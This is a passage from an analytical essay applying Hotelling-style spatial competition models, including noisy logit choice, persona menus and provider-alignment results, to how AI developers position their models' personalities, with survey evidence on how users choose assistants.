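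Adding prices makes the assumption less important. Economides and colleagues let firms enter in sequence and then set prices together. With three firms, the first locates at 0.58, the second at 0.09 and the third at 0.94, and earlier entrants earn more. Once all three are in place, the first would earn more at 0.515, midway between its rivals. By the revenue formula above, moving there would raise its revenue by only 2.4%, so a fairly small relocation cost would keep it where it is.

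Economides and colleagues also study the case where the number of firms isn't fixed. For some levels of entry cost, early firms stand closer together than they would like in order to keep a newcomer out. If entry is cheap enough, they can't keep the newcomer out, and the pattern of positions is completely different with one more firm. Positions that are stable for today's developers may therefore not be stable after another company enters.

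Even if developers settle, the result may not be good for users. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, model AI providers that commit to how their models will converse before users choose among them. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, some equilibria leave users with uninformative models. This can happen even under a condition that would give every user a good outcome if providers could personalise.

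### Users who would rather have no model

In the basic game, a user at 0 will use a model at 1 if nothing is closer. If users instead go without a model when every one is too far away, an outer developer that moves inward may lose users at its end of the axis.

*Spatial competition with unit-demand functions* (Fournier, Van der Straeten and Weibull, 2020) proves that a pure equilibrium always exists in a game like this, where prices are fixed and users' tastes are symmetric around a single peak. Both developers choose the centre if users' reach is long, stand some way apart if it is shorter, and have no potential users in common if it is very short. When tastes follow a bell curve, the developers share the centre only if a model there would be acceptable to at least about three quarters of users, and they have no potential users in common if it would be acceptable to fewer than about 45%.

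But the theorem covers only two firms, which have an equilibrium even without limited reach. It does not apply to three firms, where the problem arises.

Three developers can be worked out directly if users are evenly spread and all have the same reach *r*. If *r* is at most 1/6, the developers can stand at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 without competing for any users, and none of them could do better anywhere. For a longer reach:

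- An outer developer closer than *r* to its end of the axis gains by moving inward, as in the ordinary game. Once it is *r* away, a further step loses users at the end twice as fast as it wins them from the middle developer. So the outer two stand at *r* and 1 − *r*.
- The middle developer has half the stretch between them, which is ½ − *r*.
- If it jumps over a neighbour, it gets at most *r*. It stays put if ½ − *r* is at least *r*, which means that *r* is at most 1/4.

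With a reach of 0.2, for example, the developers settle at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with 35%, 30% and 35% of the users. All users are served, so settling doesn't depend on leaving some unserved. If *r* is above 1/4, the middle developer always gains by jumping, and arrangements in which developers share a point also fail.

This equilibrium, unlike those for four or five developers, can survive a slightly uneven spread of users. If users are a little denser towards the right, the middle developer moves from 0.5 to 0.6. It stops there because moving further would put users on its left out of reach faster than it gained new ones on its right. The outer developers have no reason to move in response, so all three are in equilibrium again.

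Real users differ in how much they will put up with. *Hotelling Games with Random Tolerance Intervals* allows for this and shows that with three or more sellers, the only possible equilibrium has them evenly spaced, with equal stretches left over at the two ends. Whether this arrangement is an equilibrium depends on how tolerance varies. If each user's tolerances to the left and right are drawn separately from an exponential distribution, it is an equilibrium only if users are picky enough, and how picky depends on the number of sellers. The paper also describes a related game by Feldman and colleagues that has an equilibrium for any number of sellers, but customers in that game choose at random among all the sellers within reach rather than going to the closest.

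Limited reach can therefore solve the three-seller problem, but only under a strong assumption about users. A reach of 1/4 means that half of them would refuse to use a model in the exact middle of the axis, even if it were the only one available. That seems too fussy for warmth or bluntness, since people put up with a slightly irritating assistant if it does the work. It is more plausible for an axis from permissive to cautious. A novelist who needs violent scenes has no use for a model that won't write them, even if no other model comes closer to what the novelist wants.

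## The case that a single line is the wrong model

In both cases so far, each developer has one position and one aim, which is to win a larger share of users. Actual AI developers may have more than one of each. ChatGPT users can choose among several personas, and some developers have reasons for their model's values that have little to do with winning users. On this view, the three-seller theorem does not apply to AI companies, because its assumptions don't describe them.

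### One developer, many personas

In autumn 2026, OpenAI offers seven personalities in ChatGPT: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains that users can also set each of four traits (warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists) to more, default or less. That allows 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations, though many must be hard to tell apart.

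Users who want something else can write custom instructions, which tell the model about the user and how it should respond, according to OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026). Memory also personalizes responses for people who never open the settings. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* describes a background process that picks out details from past chats, so users don't have to save each preference by hand.

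Other settings cover what a model does as well as how it sounds. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, and each user defines what their dot may do on its own. Since November, eligible online businesses in the United States have also been able to publish agents inside ChatGPT. These agents answer customers' questions from information the business supplies, according to OpenAI's *Nota Keluaran* (2026), the Malay edition of its release notes.

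OpenAI isn't alone in this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems* collects examples from 2023 to 2025. Google let subscribers build "Gems", customised versions of Gemini such as an upbeat running coach, and Meta launched 28 characters with backstories. The Forum distinguishes personality (a model's human-like manner) from personalisation (its adaptation to one person's history and preferences). In the location game, a menu of personalities gives a developer several positions on the axis, and personalisation gives it a different position for each user.

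In November 2025, when ChatGPT had more than 800 million users, Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that "one default clearly can't meet everyone's needs". Simo also said that most people want a single assistant that is empathetic at some times and direct at others, and that can tell when each is wanted. A single line can't represent someone who wants warmth when talking about their health and bluntness when editing a report, because they have no fixed favourite point. An AI model that stays at one position will suit them only part of the time.

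### Sellers with several outlets

Economists have written little about location games in which each firm has several outlets. In *Spatial multiproduct competition*, Kilani and de Palma (2023) study firms on a circle that choose their locations and then their prices, with the squared mismatch cost. Drawing on earlier work by Martinez-Giralt and Neven, they describe three effects of opening a second outlet: the firm's share rises at given prices, but competition pushes prices down, and the new outlet takes some customers from the firm's old one.

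The last two effects can outweigh the first. Suppose one firm has one outlet and its rival has two, all equally far apart. By Kilani and de Palma's formulas, the rival serves 56% of customers instead of 50%, but it makes 18% less profit than it would with a single outlet opposite the other firm. It would therefore close the second outlet even if running it cost nothing. When two firms have two outlets each and can put them anywhere, each firm puts both in the same place, as far as possible from its rival. Each then earns four times as much as it would if the two firms' outlets alternated around the circle at equal distances.

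In Kilani and de Palma's model, when firms can locate freely, each one ends up with its own continuous stretch of the circle, as if one company sold all the warm personas and another all the blunt ones. The AI market doesn't look much like this, since OpenAI's menu runs from Friendly to Cynical. Pricing may explain the difference. The firms in the model charge a separate price at each outlet, but a ChatGPT subscriber pays the same for every personality. When Kilani and de Palma instead require each firm to charge one price everywhere, rivals compete directly, which lowers their profits and benefits customers.

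If prices are fixed, as in the three-seller game, only the effect on share remains. A user who switches from Default to Friendly is still a ChatGPT user, so OpenAI loses no share when users move between its personalities.

### A menu that removes a rival's gain

In a fixed-price example, a menu of personas can give three developers a pure equilibrium. Suppose first that there is no menu, so each developer offers one persona, and that users are spread evenly along an axis from 0 to 1. If A and B are both at 0.25 and C is at 0.75, A and B each get 25% of users and C gets 50%. These positions are not an equilibrium, because C can move to 0.26 and get 74.5%.

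Now A adds a second persona at 0.75. C shares the right half of the axis with it and drops to 25%. Moving to 0.26 no longer helps C, because A's second persona would keep the users on the right and C would still get 25%. The positions now match the four-developer equilibrium described earlier, with A owning two of them, so neither B nor C can gain by moving. A has 50%. It can move both personas at once, but every other placement gives it less. For example, 0.26 and 0.74 would give it 49%.

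Three developers with two personas each can settle too. For example, A could place its personas at 1/6 and 1/2, B at 1/2 and 5/6, and C at 1/6 and 5/6. Each developer then has a third of the users. Wherever one developer moves its personas, its rivals still occupy all three points, so each of its personas can get at most a sixth of the users, and the developer can't gain by moving.

A slight slope in the user distribution breaks these arrangements, as it does the four-developer one. Menus also don't help if developers copy each other's. Suppose all three developers offer the same seven evenly spaced personas and each has a third of the users. One of them can shift its whole menu to the right by 0.01, win the users just to the right of every rival persona, and get 49.5%. The gain is the same for identical, evenly spaced menus of any size, although the shift makes hardly any difference to users.

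Complete personalisation would remove that gain. If every model adapted exactly to every user, no model would be closer to anyone than another, and each developer would have a third of the users. A developer that stopped adapting to some users could only lose them, so complete personalisation is a pure equilibrium for any number of developers, any user distribution and any number of axes. But current models don't adapt that well. Neowin reports that in OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's score for following users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. While personalisation is incomplete, developers can compete to do it better, but they would be competing on quality, where all of them want to move in the same direction.

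### Providers with aims of their own

A menu gives a developer more positions but leaves its aim unchanged. Two related papers change the aim. The first, released in 2025, deals with a single user. Collina, Goel and colleagues, in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (revised 2026), set up the game like this:

1. Each AI provider commits to a rule for how its model will converse. The rule represents the trained model.
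2. The user sees what the models are like and decides how to use them.
3. The user talks to the models, learns what they can, and takes an action, such as prescribing a drug.
4. The action determines everyone's payoff. Providers care about what the user does, and they get their payoffs whether or not the user chose their model.

In the paper's main example, drug companies sponsor medical models for doctors. Each model aims at the patient's benefit but also favours its sponsor's drugs, so no model's aim fully matches the doctor's. But each drug has one manufacturer, so any prescription benefits exactly one sponsor. If the models' biases are equally strong, the average of their aims is therefore the patient's benefit plus a constant. The example satisfies a condition that Collina and colleagues call market alignment, which requires some weighted average of the providers' aims to match the user's,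 up to a constant and an error of at most *ε*.

Under this condition, competition helps the doctor. Suppose the doctor did worse in equilibrium than with a perfectly aligned model. Any company could switch to giving that model's advice, and the doctor would follow it. In equilibrium, no company gains from switching, so the companies' average payoff wouldn't rise. But that average is the patient's benefit plus a constant, so the patient wouldn't gain either, which contradicts the assumption. With an error of *ε*, the doctor gets within 2*ε* of what a perfectly aligned model would provide. The argument also requires that it makes no difference which company gives the good advice if the doctor can consult all the models at once, but not if the doctor tests them and then uses only one.

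This game has a pure equilibrium whenever a provider can tell the user everything useful that it knows. If at least two providers do so, neither has a reason to change, because the user would still learn everything from the other. Three of Hotelling's sellers can't stay at one spot because a seller that moves slightly to one side wins customers.

The second paper, whose uninformative equilibria came up earlier, has many users who want different things. Collina and colleagues make an assumption they call Weak Market Alignment: each provider's payoff is a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and each user's payoff is a weighted sum of the providers' parts for that user. If providers can personalise, each can change what it tells one user without changing what it tells the others. The single-user argument then applies to each user, so all of them do about as well as they would with a perfectly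 aligned model that knew only what the providers know in common.

The argument fails in what the paper calls the anonymous game, where every user gets the same model. In a version of the paper's counterexample with simple numbers, two users each try to guess a number from 1 to 20 that both providers know. A correct guess is worth 1 to a user, a wrong guess 0, and declining to guess 0.1. A blind guess is worth 0.05 on average, so an uninformed user declines. Provider 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 guesses correctly and 2/3 if user 2 declines. Provider 2 has the same payoffs with the users swapped.

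| What the providers do | User 1 gets | User 2 gets | Provider 1 gets | Provider 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reveals the number | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Provider 1 tells both users | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Provider 1 tells only user 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each provider tells its own user | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the anonymous game, a provider has to tell both users the number or tell neither. Telling them would cut provider 1's payoff from 2/3 to 1/3, so silence is an equilibrium. With personalisation, provider 1 gains by telling user 1 alone. That leaves provider 2 with nothing, so it tells user 2 and gets 1/3. Both providers end up worse off than if they had stayed silent, and both users know the number.

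The anonymous game in this example also has a good equilibrium, in which both providers tell everyone, because neither can then take the information back on its own. The developers can settle in either version of the game, but personalisation rules out the equilibrium that is bad for users.

Collina and colleagues also give conditions under which users do well without personalisation. The main condition is that each provider's payoff is a weighted sum of the users' payoffs. In one proof, a model uses its first message to find out which kind of user it is talking to, then behaves accordingly. Users have no reason to lie, because the honest answer gets them the treatment they like best. A personality menu does something similar. Users are less secure than under real personalisation, though, because a newcomer with unusual preferences can lead the provider to withhold information from everyone.

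Collina and colleagues tested whether the two conditions are realistic using survey data, treating demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. A weighted mix of models matched a group's answers better than the best single model did, and the match improved as they added models. The condition for the anonymous game fitted less well, with errors about 30% to 40% larger. This evidence is indirect because the models weren't competing for users, their survey answers only roughly represent what a company wants, and the test measured the typical error, while the theorems depend on the largest one.

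Neither paper shows that developers will settle on a persona. The theorems describe how well users do in any equilibrium. They also assume that a provider doesn't care whether people use its model. That assumption fits a drug company sponsoring a medical assistant much better than a company that earns its money from subscriptions.

### Positions chosen for other reasons

Some companies probably care about more than their share of users. Asimov Addendum argues that Anthropic and Musk's xAI first chose their models' values for cultural reasons. Anthropic trained Claude on a written constitution. When early testers found that Grok's political answers were left of centre, near ChatGPT's, Musk said xAI would shift them. Google, by contrast, had a conversational model by 2021 but didn't release it, because a chatbot that answered questions directly threatened a search business worth more than $160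 billion a year.

Law and safety also limit which personas a developer can choose. The Future of Privacy Forum says that personality and personalisation now affect American law on product liability, consumer protection and data protection. Simo wrote that a model shouldn't just tell people what they want to hear, and that OpenAI debates how to put long-term value ahead of short-term satisfaction. If OpenAI acts on this, it gives up some personas that users would reward. Developers also sell to businesses, and a business that puts an agent in front of its own customers may want it to be polite and predictable even if many of those customers would enjoy something livelier.

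Convictions don't have to be absolute to stop the chase. In the earlier table, the developers start at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose each thinks its own position is the right one. An outer developer gains half a percentage point of share for every 0.01 it moves towards the middle. If it minds each such step at least as much as losing half a percent of all users, it stays where it is. The middle developer gains nothing by moving, so all three are in equilibrium. If the outer developers' convictions are slightly stronger than that and the middle developer has some too, a slightly uneven spread of users doesn't upset the equilibrium.

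But cultural motives can also keep developers from settling on a persona. Asimov Addendum uses the term *schismogenesis*, which the anthropologist Gregory Bateson used in the 1930s for the way groups grow apart through repeated contact. In the symmetrical form, each side responds to the other with more of the same behavior, as when AI companies try to outdo each other's promises about safety. In the complementary form, one side becomes what the other isn't, as with Grok. Asimov Addendum acknowledges an incomplete memory of this distinction. Bateson thought that either process, unchecked, would end in breakdown.

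A developer that defines its persona against its rivals has a reason to move whenever they do. Two developers that both want to be different can settle at opposite ends of the axis. But if one wants to resemble the other, and the other wants to be unlike anyone, even two developers can't settle, because one of them is dissatisfied wherever they stand. So if developers care about more than market share, the theorem's argument for endless movement no longer applies, but that doesn't show that they will stop.

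### Defaults and limits

A defender of the single-line model can reply that menus cover only part of what developers compete over. According to OpenAI, changing ChatGPT's personality doesn't change what it can do or the safety rules it follows. A user who finds ChatGPT too cautious won't get a more permissive model by choosing the Cynical personality, and may have to go to another company. Each developer still has something close to a single position on the axis from permissive to cautious.

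That reply is weaker than it looks. The theorem assumes that each developer picks a single position and picks it to win users. The second assumption seems doubtful on this axis, because it is also where law, safety and principle matter most. On tone, developers have more freedom to please users, but they can offer several options, so the first assumption seems doubtful there.

The default persona fits the description better. It is a single position, and new users meet it first. Users also notice when it moves. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reported that people had "openly rebelled" over changes to ChatGPT's personality, when presets were already available. Six months later, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that even subtle changes to a chatbot's tone could cause a backlash. The same update brought enhanced personalisation to two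 paid plans first, so free users relied on the standard version for longer.

How much this matters depends on how many people stick with the default. Suppose half of users do, and choose a model by its default alone, while the other half can get the persona they want from any developer. Three developers then compete as in the original game, but for only half the market. If the tastes of the users who stick with the default are spread evenly along the axis, some developer can always gain at least about five percentage points of the whole market by moving its default, half the figure for the game without menus.

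## How strictly users choose the closest model

That gain of five points, like nearly every gain so far, depends on the nearest-choice rule, which assumes that every user picks the closest model with certainty. Suppose three developers are all at 0.5 and one moves to 0.51. A user at 0.9 is now 0.39 away from the mover's model and 0.40 away from the other two. The move raises this user's chance of choosing the mover from one in three to 100%, and it does the same for everyone else on the right.

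The three-seller proof relies on that jump to rule out three developers at the same point. But few people would switch chatbots because another was 1% closer to their taste in bluntness. If users respond only slightly to small differences, the proof fails, and three developers at one point may be in equilibrium.

### A rule with some slack

The usual replacement is the *noisy-choice rule*, which economists call the logit model. Closer models get chosen more often, but not always. If *d*ᵢ is the distance from a user's favourite point to model *i*, the chance that the user picks that model is

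exp(−*d*ᵢ²/*t*) ÷ [the sum of exp(−*d*ⱼ²/*t*) over all models *j*]

The number *t* is the *temperature*, and it measures how often users pick a more distant model. Take a user at 0.7 who can choose among models at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9:

| Temperature | Model at 0.5 | Model at 0.6 | Model at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest choice | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 4.5% | 90.9% | 4.5% |
| 0.05 | 26.2% | 47.7% | 26.2% |
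| 0.5 | 32.7% | 34.7% | 32.7% |

The noise can arise even when users choose carefully. The formula follows if each user scores every model by its closeness plus a random part for everything the developer can't see, and the random parts have a certain bell-like distribution. *Competitive Location Models* (Eiselt, Marianov and Drezner, 2019) mentions two other reasons for a customer to choose the second-best shop. The customer may want variety, or the "customer" may really be a group of people whose rankings differ.

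At a temperature of 0.05, moving from 0.5 to 0.51 barely changes the mover's market share, although the same move won half the market under the nearest-choice rule. The chance that a user at 0.9 chooses the mover rises from 33.3% to 36.9%, but the chance for a user at 0.1 falls from 33.3% to 29.8%, so the two changes nearly cancel.

### When the middle holds

De Palma, Thisse and colleagues (1985) showed in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Holds under Sufficient Heterogeneity* that any number of firms will all locate at the centre of the market if there is enough noise of this kind, meaning that customers' tastes differ enough in ways unrelated to location. The firms also set prices, and they still charge more than their costs despite sharing a location, because a slightly lower price doesn't win every customer. Ginsburgh, de Palma and Thisse (1987) then studied the three-firm case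 in *On existence of location equilibria in the 3-firm hotelling problem*.

For fixed prices and squared distances, a short calculation can test how much noise is enough. All *n* developers start at the users' mean, and *V* is the variance of users' favourite points. One developer then moves a small distance *δ* to the right.

- For a user who is *u* to the right of the mean, the mover's squared distance changes by *δ*² − 2*δu*. Call this change, divided by *t*, the user's *penalty*. It is negative for users who like the move.
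- With penalty *p*, the user picks the mover with probability 1/[1 + (*n* − 1)e^*p*]. For small *p*, this is about 1/*n* − *qp* + ½*q*(1 − 2/*n*)*p*², where *q* is (1/*n*)(1 − 1/*n*).
- Across all users, *u* averages zero and *u*² averages *V*. So *p* averages *δ*²/*t*, and *p*² averages about 4*δ*²*V*/*t*².
- The mover's share therefore changes by about (*qδ*²/*t*) × [2*V*(1 − 2/*n*)/*t* − 1].

The bracket is zero or negative when *t* is at least 2*V*(1 − 2/*n*). Above that temperature, no developer gains by moving slightly away from the others.

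The bracket contains two opposing effects. Moving a model away from the mean makes it worse for the average user, which reduces its developer's share. But when a developer has less than half the market, users who like the move add slightly more to its share than users who dislike it by the same amount take away. This second effect matters more when users differ more and when there are more rivals, and it disappears when there are only two developers.

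If users are spread evenly along a line of length 1, *V* is 1/12, and the threshold for three developers is 1/18, or about 0.056. Larger moves need checking as well as small ones. At a temperature of exactly 1/18, each developer has a third of the users when all three are at the centre. A developer that leaves ends up with very slightly less than that (33.3%) after a move of 0.05, 33.2% after 0.1, 31.8% after 0.2 and 29.0% after 0.3. Three developers at 0.5 are then in a pure equilibrium, which the theorem rules out only when users always choose the closest model.

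The change is also fairly small. At that temperature, a user at the end of the line is still about 90 times as likely to choose a model at their own point as one at the centre. The next table shows the results for stricter and looser users.

| Temperature | Preference of a user at the end for a model at their own point over one at the centre | Best share from leaving the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | About 70 billion to 1 | 41.7% |
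| 0.03 | About 4,200 to 1 | 36.0% |
| 0.05 | About 150 to 1 | 33.5% |
| 1/18 | 90 to 1 | No gain |
| 0.1 | 12 to 1 | No gain |

Under the nearest-choice rule, the last column would read "almost 50%". The incentive to leave shrinks gradually as users become less strict about choosing the closest model, and it's under three percentage points even when users at the ends are almost perfectly strict.

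Most users are less strict than the 90-to-1 figure suggests, because squared distance exaggerates differences at the ends and flattens them near the middle. At the same temperature, a user at 0.75 prefers a model at their own point to one at the centre by only 3 to 1, and a user at 0.6 by 1.2 to 1. If the mismatch cost instead rises in proportion to distance, the same method gives a threshold of ½(1 − 2/*n*) for evenly spread users. For three developers that is 1/6, at which a user at the end prefers their own point by 20 to 1. With proportional costs, users therefore have to choose less strictly before developers stay at the centre.

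This equilibrium is more robust than the ones for four or more developers, which a slight slope in the user distribution destroys. The test depends only on the number of developers and the mean and variance of the user distribution. If users lean a little to one side, the mean shifts and the developers move with it, staying together as long as the temperature is comfortably above the threshold. Adding a second axis doesn't change much either, since the test then has to hold along the direction in which users differ most.

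Clustering is harder to sustain with more developers. If users are evenly spread, the threshold temperature is 0.1 for five developers and 0.13 for nine. At those temperatures, a user at either end prefers a model at their own position to one at the center by about 12 to 1 and 7 to 1, respectively. The test covers only small moves, so it can miss a larger move that is profitable. For example, if 60% of users are at 1 and 40% are at 0, two developers at the mean of 0.6 pass the test at any temperature. But at a temperature of 0.01, a developer that moves to 0.65 wins nearly all of the larger group and gets 58.7% of the market.

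### Weaker models leave first

Political scientists arrived at almost the same formula while trying to explain why real parties didn't converge, even though models kept predicting that they would. Voters also judge how competent a party's leader is, regardless of the party's position. Political scientists call this quality *valence*. *The Mean Voter Theorem* (Schofield, 2007) derives a condition under which parties with different valences stay at the average voter's position.

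Schofield and Ozdemir (2008), in *Political Bargaining under Democracy and Autocracy*, state the condition for convergence using a "convergence coefficient", 2*β*(1 − 2*ρ*)*σ*². Here *β* is how heavily voters weigh a party's position, *σ*² is the total variance of voters' favourite points, and *ρ* is the share of the vote the weakest party would get if all parties took the same position. Convergence can hold only if the coefficient is no greater than the number of policy dimensions. With one dimension, equal parties and *β* equal to 1/*t*, this condition is the test just derived.

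The share *ρ* accounts for unequal quality. A weak party gets few votes at the centre and does better by serving a distant group of voters well. If one of three models is so much worse than the others that it gets only 10% of users when all three share a persona, the threshold rises from 0.056 to 0.133. Users at the ends can then prefer their own point by no more than about 6.5 to 1. A laboratory with a less capable model therefore has the most to gain from an unusual persona.

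Estimates from real elections suggest that voters often choose the closest party too strictly for all parties to stay at the centre. Schofield and Ozdemir put the coefficient at 3.88 for Israel in 1996, 2.01 for Turkey in 1999 and 6.48 for Turkey in 2002. The limit was 2 in each case. Between the two Turkish elections, voters became much more sensitive to the parties' positions, with *β* rising from 0.456 to 1.445.

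But parties that leave the centre don't have to keep moving. When Schofield and Ozdemir simulated the Israeli election, they found five arrangements in which no party could gain from a small move. In all five, the two strongest parties were near the centre and the weakest ones were far out. (The real parties stood farther from the centre than the simulated ones, which Schofield and Ozdemir attribute to pressure from activists.) So failing the test rules out an equilibrium with every developer in the middle, but there may still be one with the developers apart.

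### Coming back to the centre

An equilibrium is more useful if developers return to it after a disturbance, and they don't always return to clustering at the mean. At a temperature of 1/15, slightly above the threshold for three developers, none of them gains by moving away from 0.5 while the other two stay there. But if one drifts to 0.55, perhaps because a training run went slightly wrong, the best reply for one of the others is about 0.425, which is farther from the centre than 0.55 is. The next reply is likely to be even farther out.

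If developers take turns making their best reply, they return to the cluster after a small error only if the temperature exceeds 2*V*(*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1). With three developers and evenly spread users, this threshold is 1/12, and at that temperature users at the ends prefer their own point by 20 to 1. Between 1/18 and 1/12, the cluster is an equilibrium by the usual definition, but small errors grow. The developers may then reach an arrangement in which they stand apart and none of them wants to move.

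### The Heterogeneous Data Game

Xu and colleagues studied both choice rules. The customers in their game are "data sources", such as hospitals whose patients differ. Each source has an ideal model and a weight equal to its share of the market. A source's loss from a model is the squared distance between that model and its ideal one, with some directions counting more than others depending on the source's data. A provider's payoff is the total weight of the sources that choose it.

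If each hospital stands for a type of user, this is a persona game with a few types and many axes. An important difference from Hotelling's line is that many users share exactly the same favourite point.

Under the nearest-choice rule, even two providers may have no pure equilibrium. They have one only if a single type of user has at least half the total weight, in which case both can offer that type its ideal model. For example, three types of user might sit at the corners of a triangle, with 40%, 35% and 25% of the market. Wherever one provider stands, its rival can get closer to two of the types by moving to a point on the edge between them, and any two types make up more than half the market. Both providers can't have more than half at once, so at least one can always gain by moving. Two providers on a line settle at the median, but three types that differ in several ways have no equivalent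 point.

With enough providers, the problem goes away even if users always choose the closest model. Suppose that four types of user make up 60%, 35%, 3% and 2% of the market, and that the third type is close to the first and the fourth is close to the second. Xu and colleagues show that a pure equilibrium exists for any number of providers from 8 to 19. With ten, six offer the first type's ideal model and get 10.5% of the market each, while four offer the second type's and get 9.25% each. If one of the four switched to the first type's ideal model, seven providers would share 63% of the market, so it would get 9%, less than before. No provider builds a model for the two small types, so they use the nearest one.

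A provider that moves away from a user type's ideal model loses all users of that type to the rivals still offering it. Xu and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium exists whenever there are enough providers, and they give a number that is always sufficient, which is 14 for three types with 50%, 30% and 20% of the market. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* has a similar result for Hotelling's line when users are at a limited number of points. An equilibrium exists if the number of sellers is at least 2 divided by the smallest group's share of users, so 20 sellers are enough if the smallest group has 10%.

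Both results require more providers than most people would count as serious competitors in AI. Those numbers are sufficient, but smaller ones may also work.

Under the noisy-choice rule, the only pure equilibrium at high temperatures has every provider offering the same model, the one with the lowest average loss across all sources. At low temperatures that equilibrium disappears. Many providers can then specialise instead, each offering a model very close to some type's ideal. Two providers have no pure equilibrium at low temperatures, even when one source has more than half the market and they would have an equilibrium under the strict rule. A little noise can therefore remove an equilibrium as well as create one. Noise also doesn't guarantee an equilibrium when developers must choose from a fixed pool of models.

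At intermediate temperatures, the same market can have both a clustered equilibrium and a split one. Xu and colleagues give an example with eight providers and a temperature of 0.4, where 53% of users are at 1 and 47% are at 0. In one equilibrium, all eight providers are at 0.53. In the other, four are at about 0.76 and four at about 0.30. The clustered equilibrium only just passes the local test. The variance is 0.53 × 0.47, or 0.249, which makes the threshold 0.374, slightly below the temperature of 0.4.

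The cluster of eight providers at 0.53 fails the stricter test of returning after a disturbance, where the threshold is 0.427. If a few providers moved away from 0.53, their best replies would move them farther away. The providers would hardly care, since each has about an eighth of the market either way. Users would be better off if the providers split up, because the average squared distance between a user and the model they choose would fall from 0.249 to 0.183.

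Xu and colleagues also simulated ten randomly generated markets, each with two types of user and between 2 and 30 providers. The temperature at which clustering became an equilibrium rose with the number of providers and then levelled off, as expected from the factor 1 − 2/*n*. It was often only a tenth to a fifth of the level at which their theorem guarantees a clustered equilibrium, so in most cases the providers clustered even with users much stricter than the theorem requires. Markets with both kinds of equilibrium became rarer as the number of providers grew.

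Xu and colleagues draw the policy lesson that making customers better at picking the best model encourages variety. This is slightly uncomfortable for personas, because developers settle more easily when users don't much care which persona they get, but they then settle on one persona for everybody.

### What people say about choosing an assistant

Whether real developers are above or below these thresholds depends on how much persona matters to users compared with everything else. Of the other reasons for choosing a model, only those that vary from user to user count as noise and raise the temperature. An advantage that all users value equally, such as being the most accurate model, works like a party leader's competence and pushes the weaker developers outwards.

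*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, from a survey of 388 people recruited through technology forums and professional networks in late 2025. Many didn't finish the questionnaire, and the comparisons between assistants use 237 responses or fewer. Among those who gave their occupation and usage, about four in five used AI daily, and software developers were the largest group. These respondents probably compare assistants more carefully than most users do.

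They gave different reasons for choosing different assistants. Respondents rated nine possible reasons for each one from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Highest-rated reason | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Interface design | 4.06 |
| Claude | Suits work tasks | 3.84 |
| DeepSeek | Word of mouth | 4.02 |
| Grok | Content policy | 3.69 |

Satisfaction with ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek was almost identical, at 3.78 to 3.80 out of 5. This suggests that people choose for different reasons and that no leading product is simply better, which would mean a high temperature. But the nine reasons respondents could choose from didn't include a model's manner, so nobody could say they chose a model because it was warm or blunt. Content policy was the only reason that concerned a model's values, and it ranked first only for Grok, based on 26 people's answers.

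The open-ended answers give another rough indication. Of 170 complaints, 38 were about made-up facts, 26 about refusals and filtering, 13 about wordiness and 5 about flattery. Users often complained about things a persona might cover, but they complained more about failures of ability, such as invented facts, forgotten context and poor reasoning. None of the ten most common complaints was that a model was too permissive, so the users in this group who objected to how permissive or cautious a model was seem to have found it too cautious.

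Of the 170 respondents who answered, 82% had used at least two assistants in the past six months, and 53% had used at least three. Awan and colleagues take this as a sign that switching costs are negligible. Using several assistants clearly conflicts with the assumption that each user picks only one model. It's weaker evidence for noise in users' choices, because someone who uses Claude for code and ChatGPT for emails may be choosing strictly each time, with a different favourite for each task. The ratings fit that explanation. Claude scored 4.00 for technical work against ChatGPT's 3.65, and ChatGPT scored 3.78 for help with communication against Claude's 3.37.

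If people choose a model strictly for each task, each task is a separate location game, and the nearest-choice rule could hold in all of them. Persona would matter in some tasks, such as a late-night conversation about a break-up, and hardly at all in others.

Of the Claude users, 31% had switched from another main assistant, mostly ChatGPT, compared with 9% of ChatGPT users. Respondents didn't report why they switched, so the reason could be ability, price or persona. If ChatGPT's price rose by 25%, 44% of its 69 paying users said they would keep their plan, 22% would downgrade, 20% would go to a competitor and 14% would stop using AI tools. Applying the location game would require similar data on how users would respond if a model became 25% more cautious, but respondents weren't asked about that.

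Political scientists estimate how sensitive voters are to position by asking voters where they stand, placing the parties on the same scale and comparing both with how people voted. A similar study of chatbots would need users' favourite points and models' positions on a persona axis. Awan and colleagues collected neither, so their figures can't be turned into a temperature.

### Habit is different from noise

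Habit seems to be strong. Of the ChatGPT users, 72% said it was the first AI assistant they had used. They rated it 4.16, while those who had come from another assistant rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues suggest that people become attached to what they know. The gap could also come from selection, because people who try a second assistant may be harder to please.

Loyal users and noisy users both ignore a rival that moves slightly closer, but they affect developers' incentive to leave the centre differently. The incentive disappears when users' choices are random enough, meaning the temperature is high enough. Users who never leave their assistant only reduce it, as menus do, if everyone else chooses the nearest model.

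Habit can completely remove the incentive to move if users switch only when another model is closer by more than a set margin. Suppose that margin is 0.2, the developers are at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and every user starts with the closest model. No user is more than 0.2 from their current model, so no rival can be closer by more than 0.2, and no developer can win existing users by moving. New users have no habit and compare all the models, so the margin protects these positions less in a fast-growing market.

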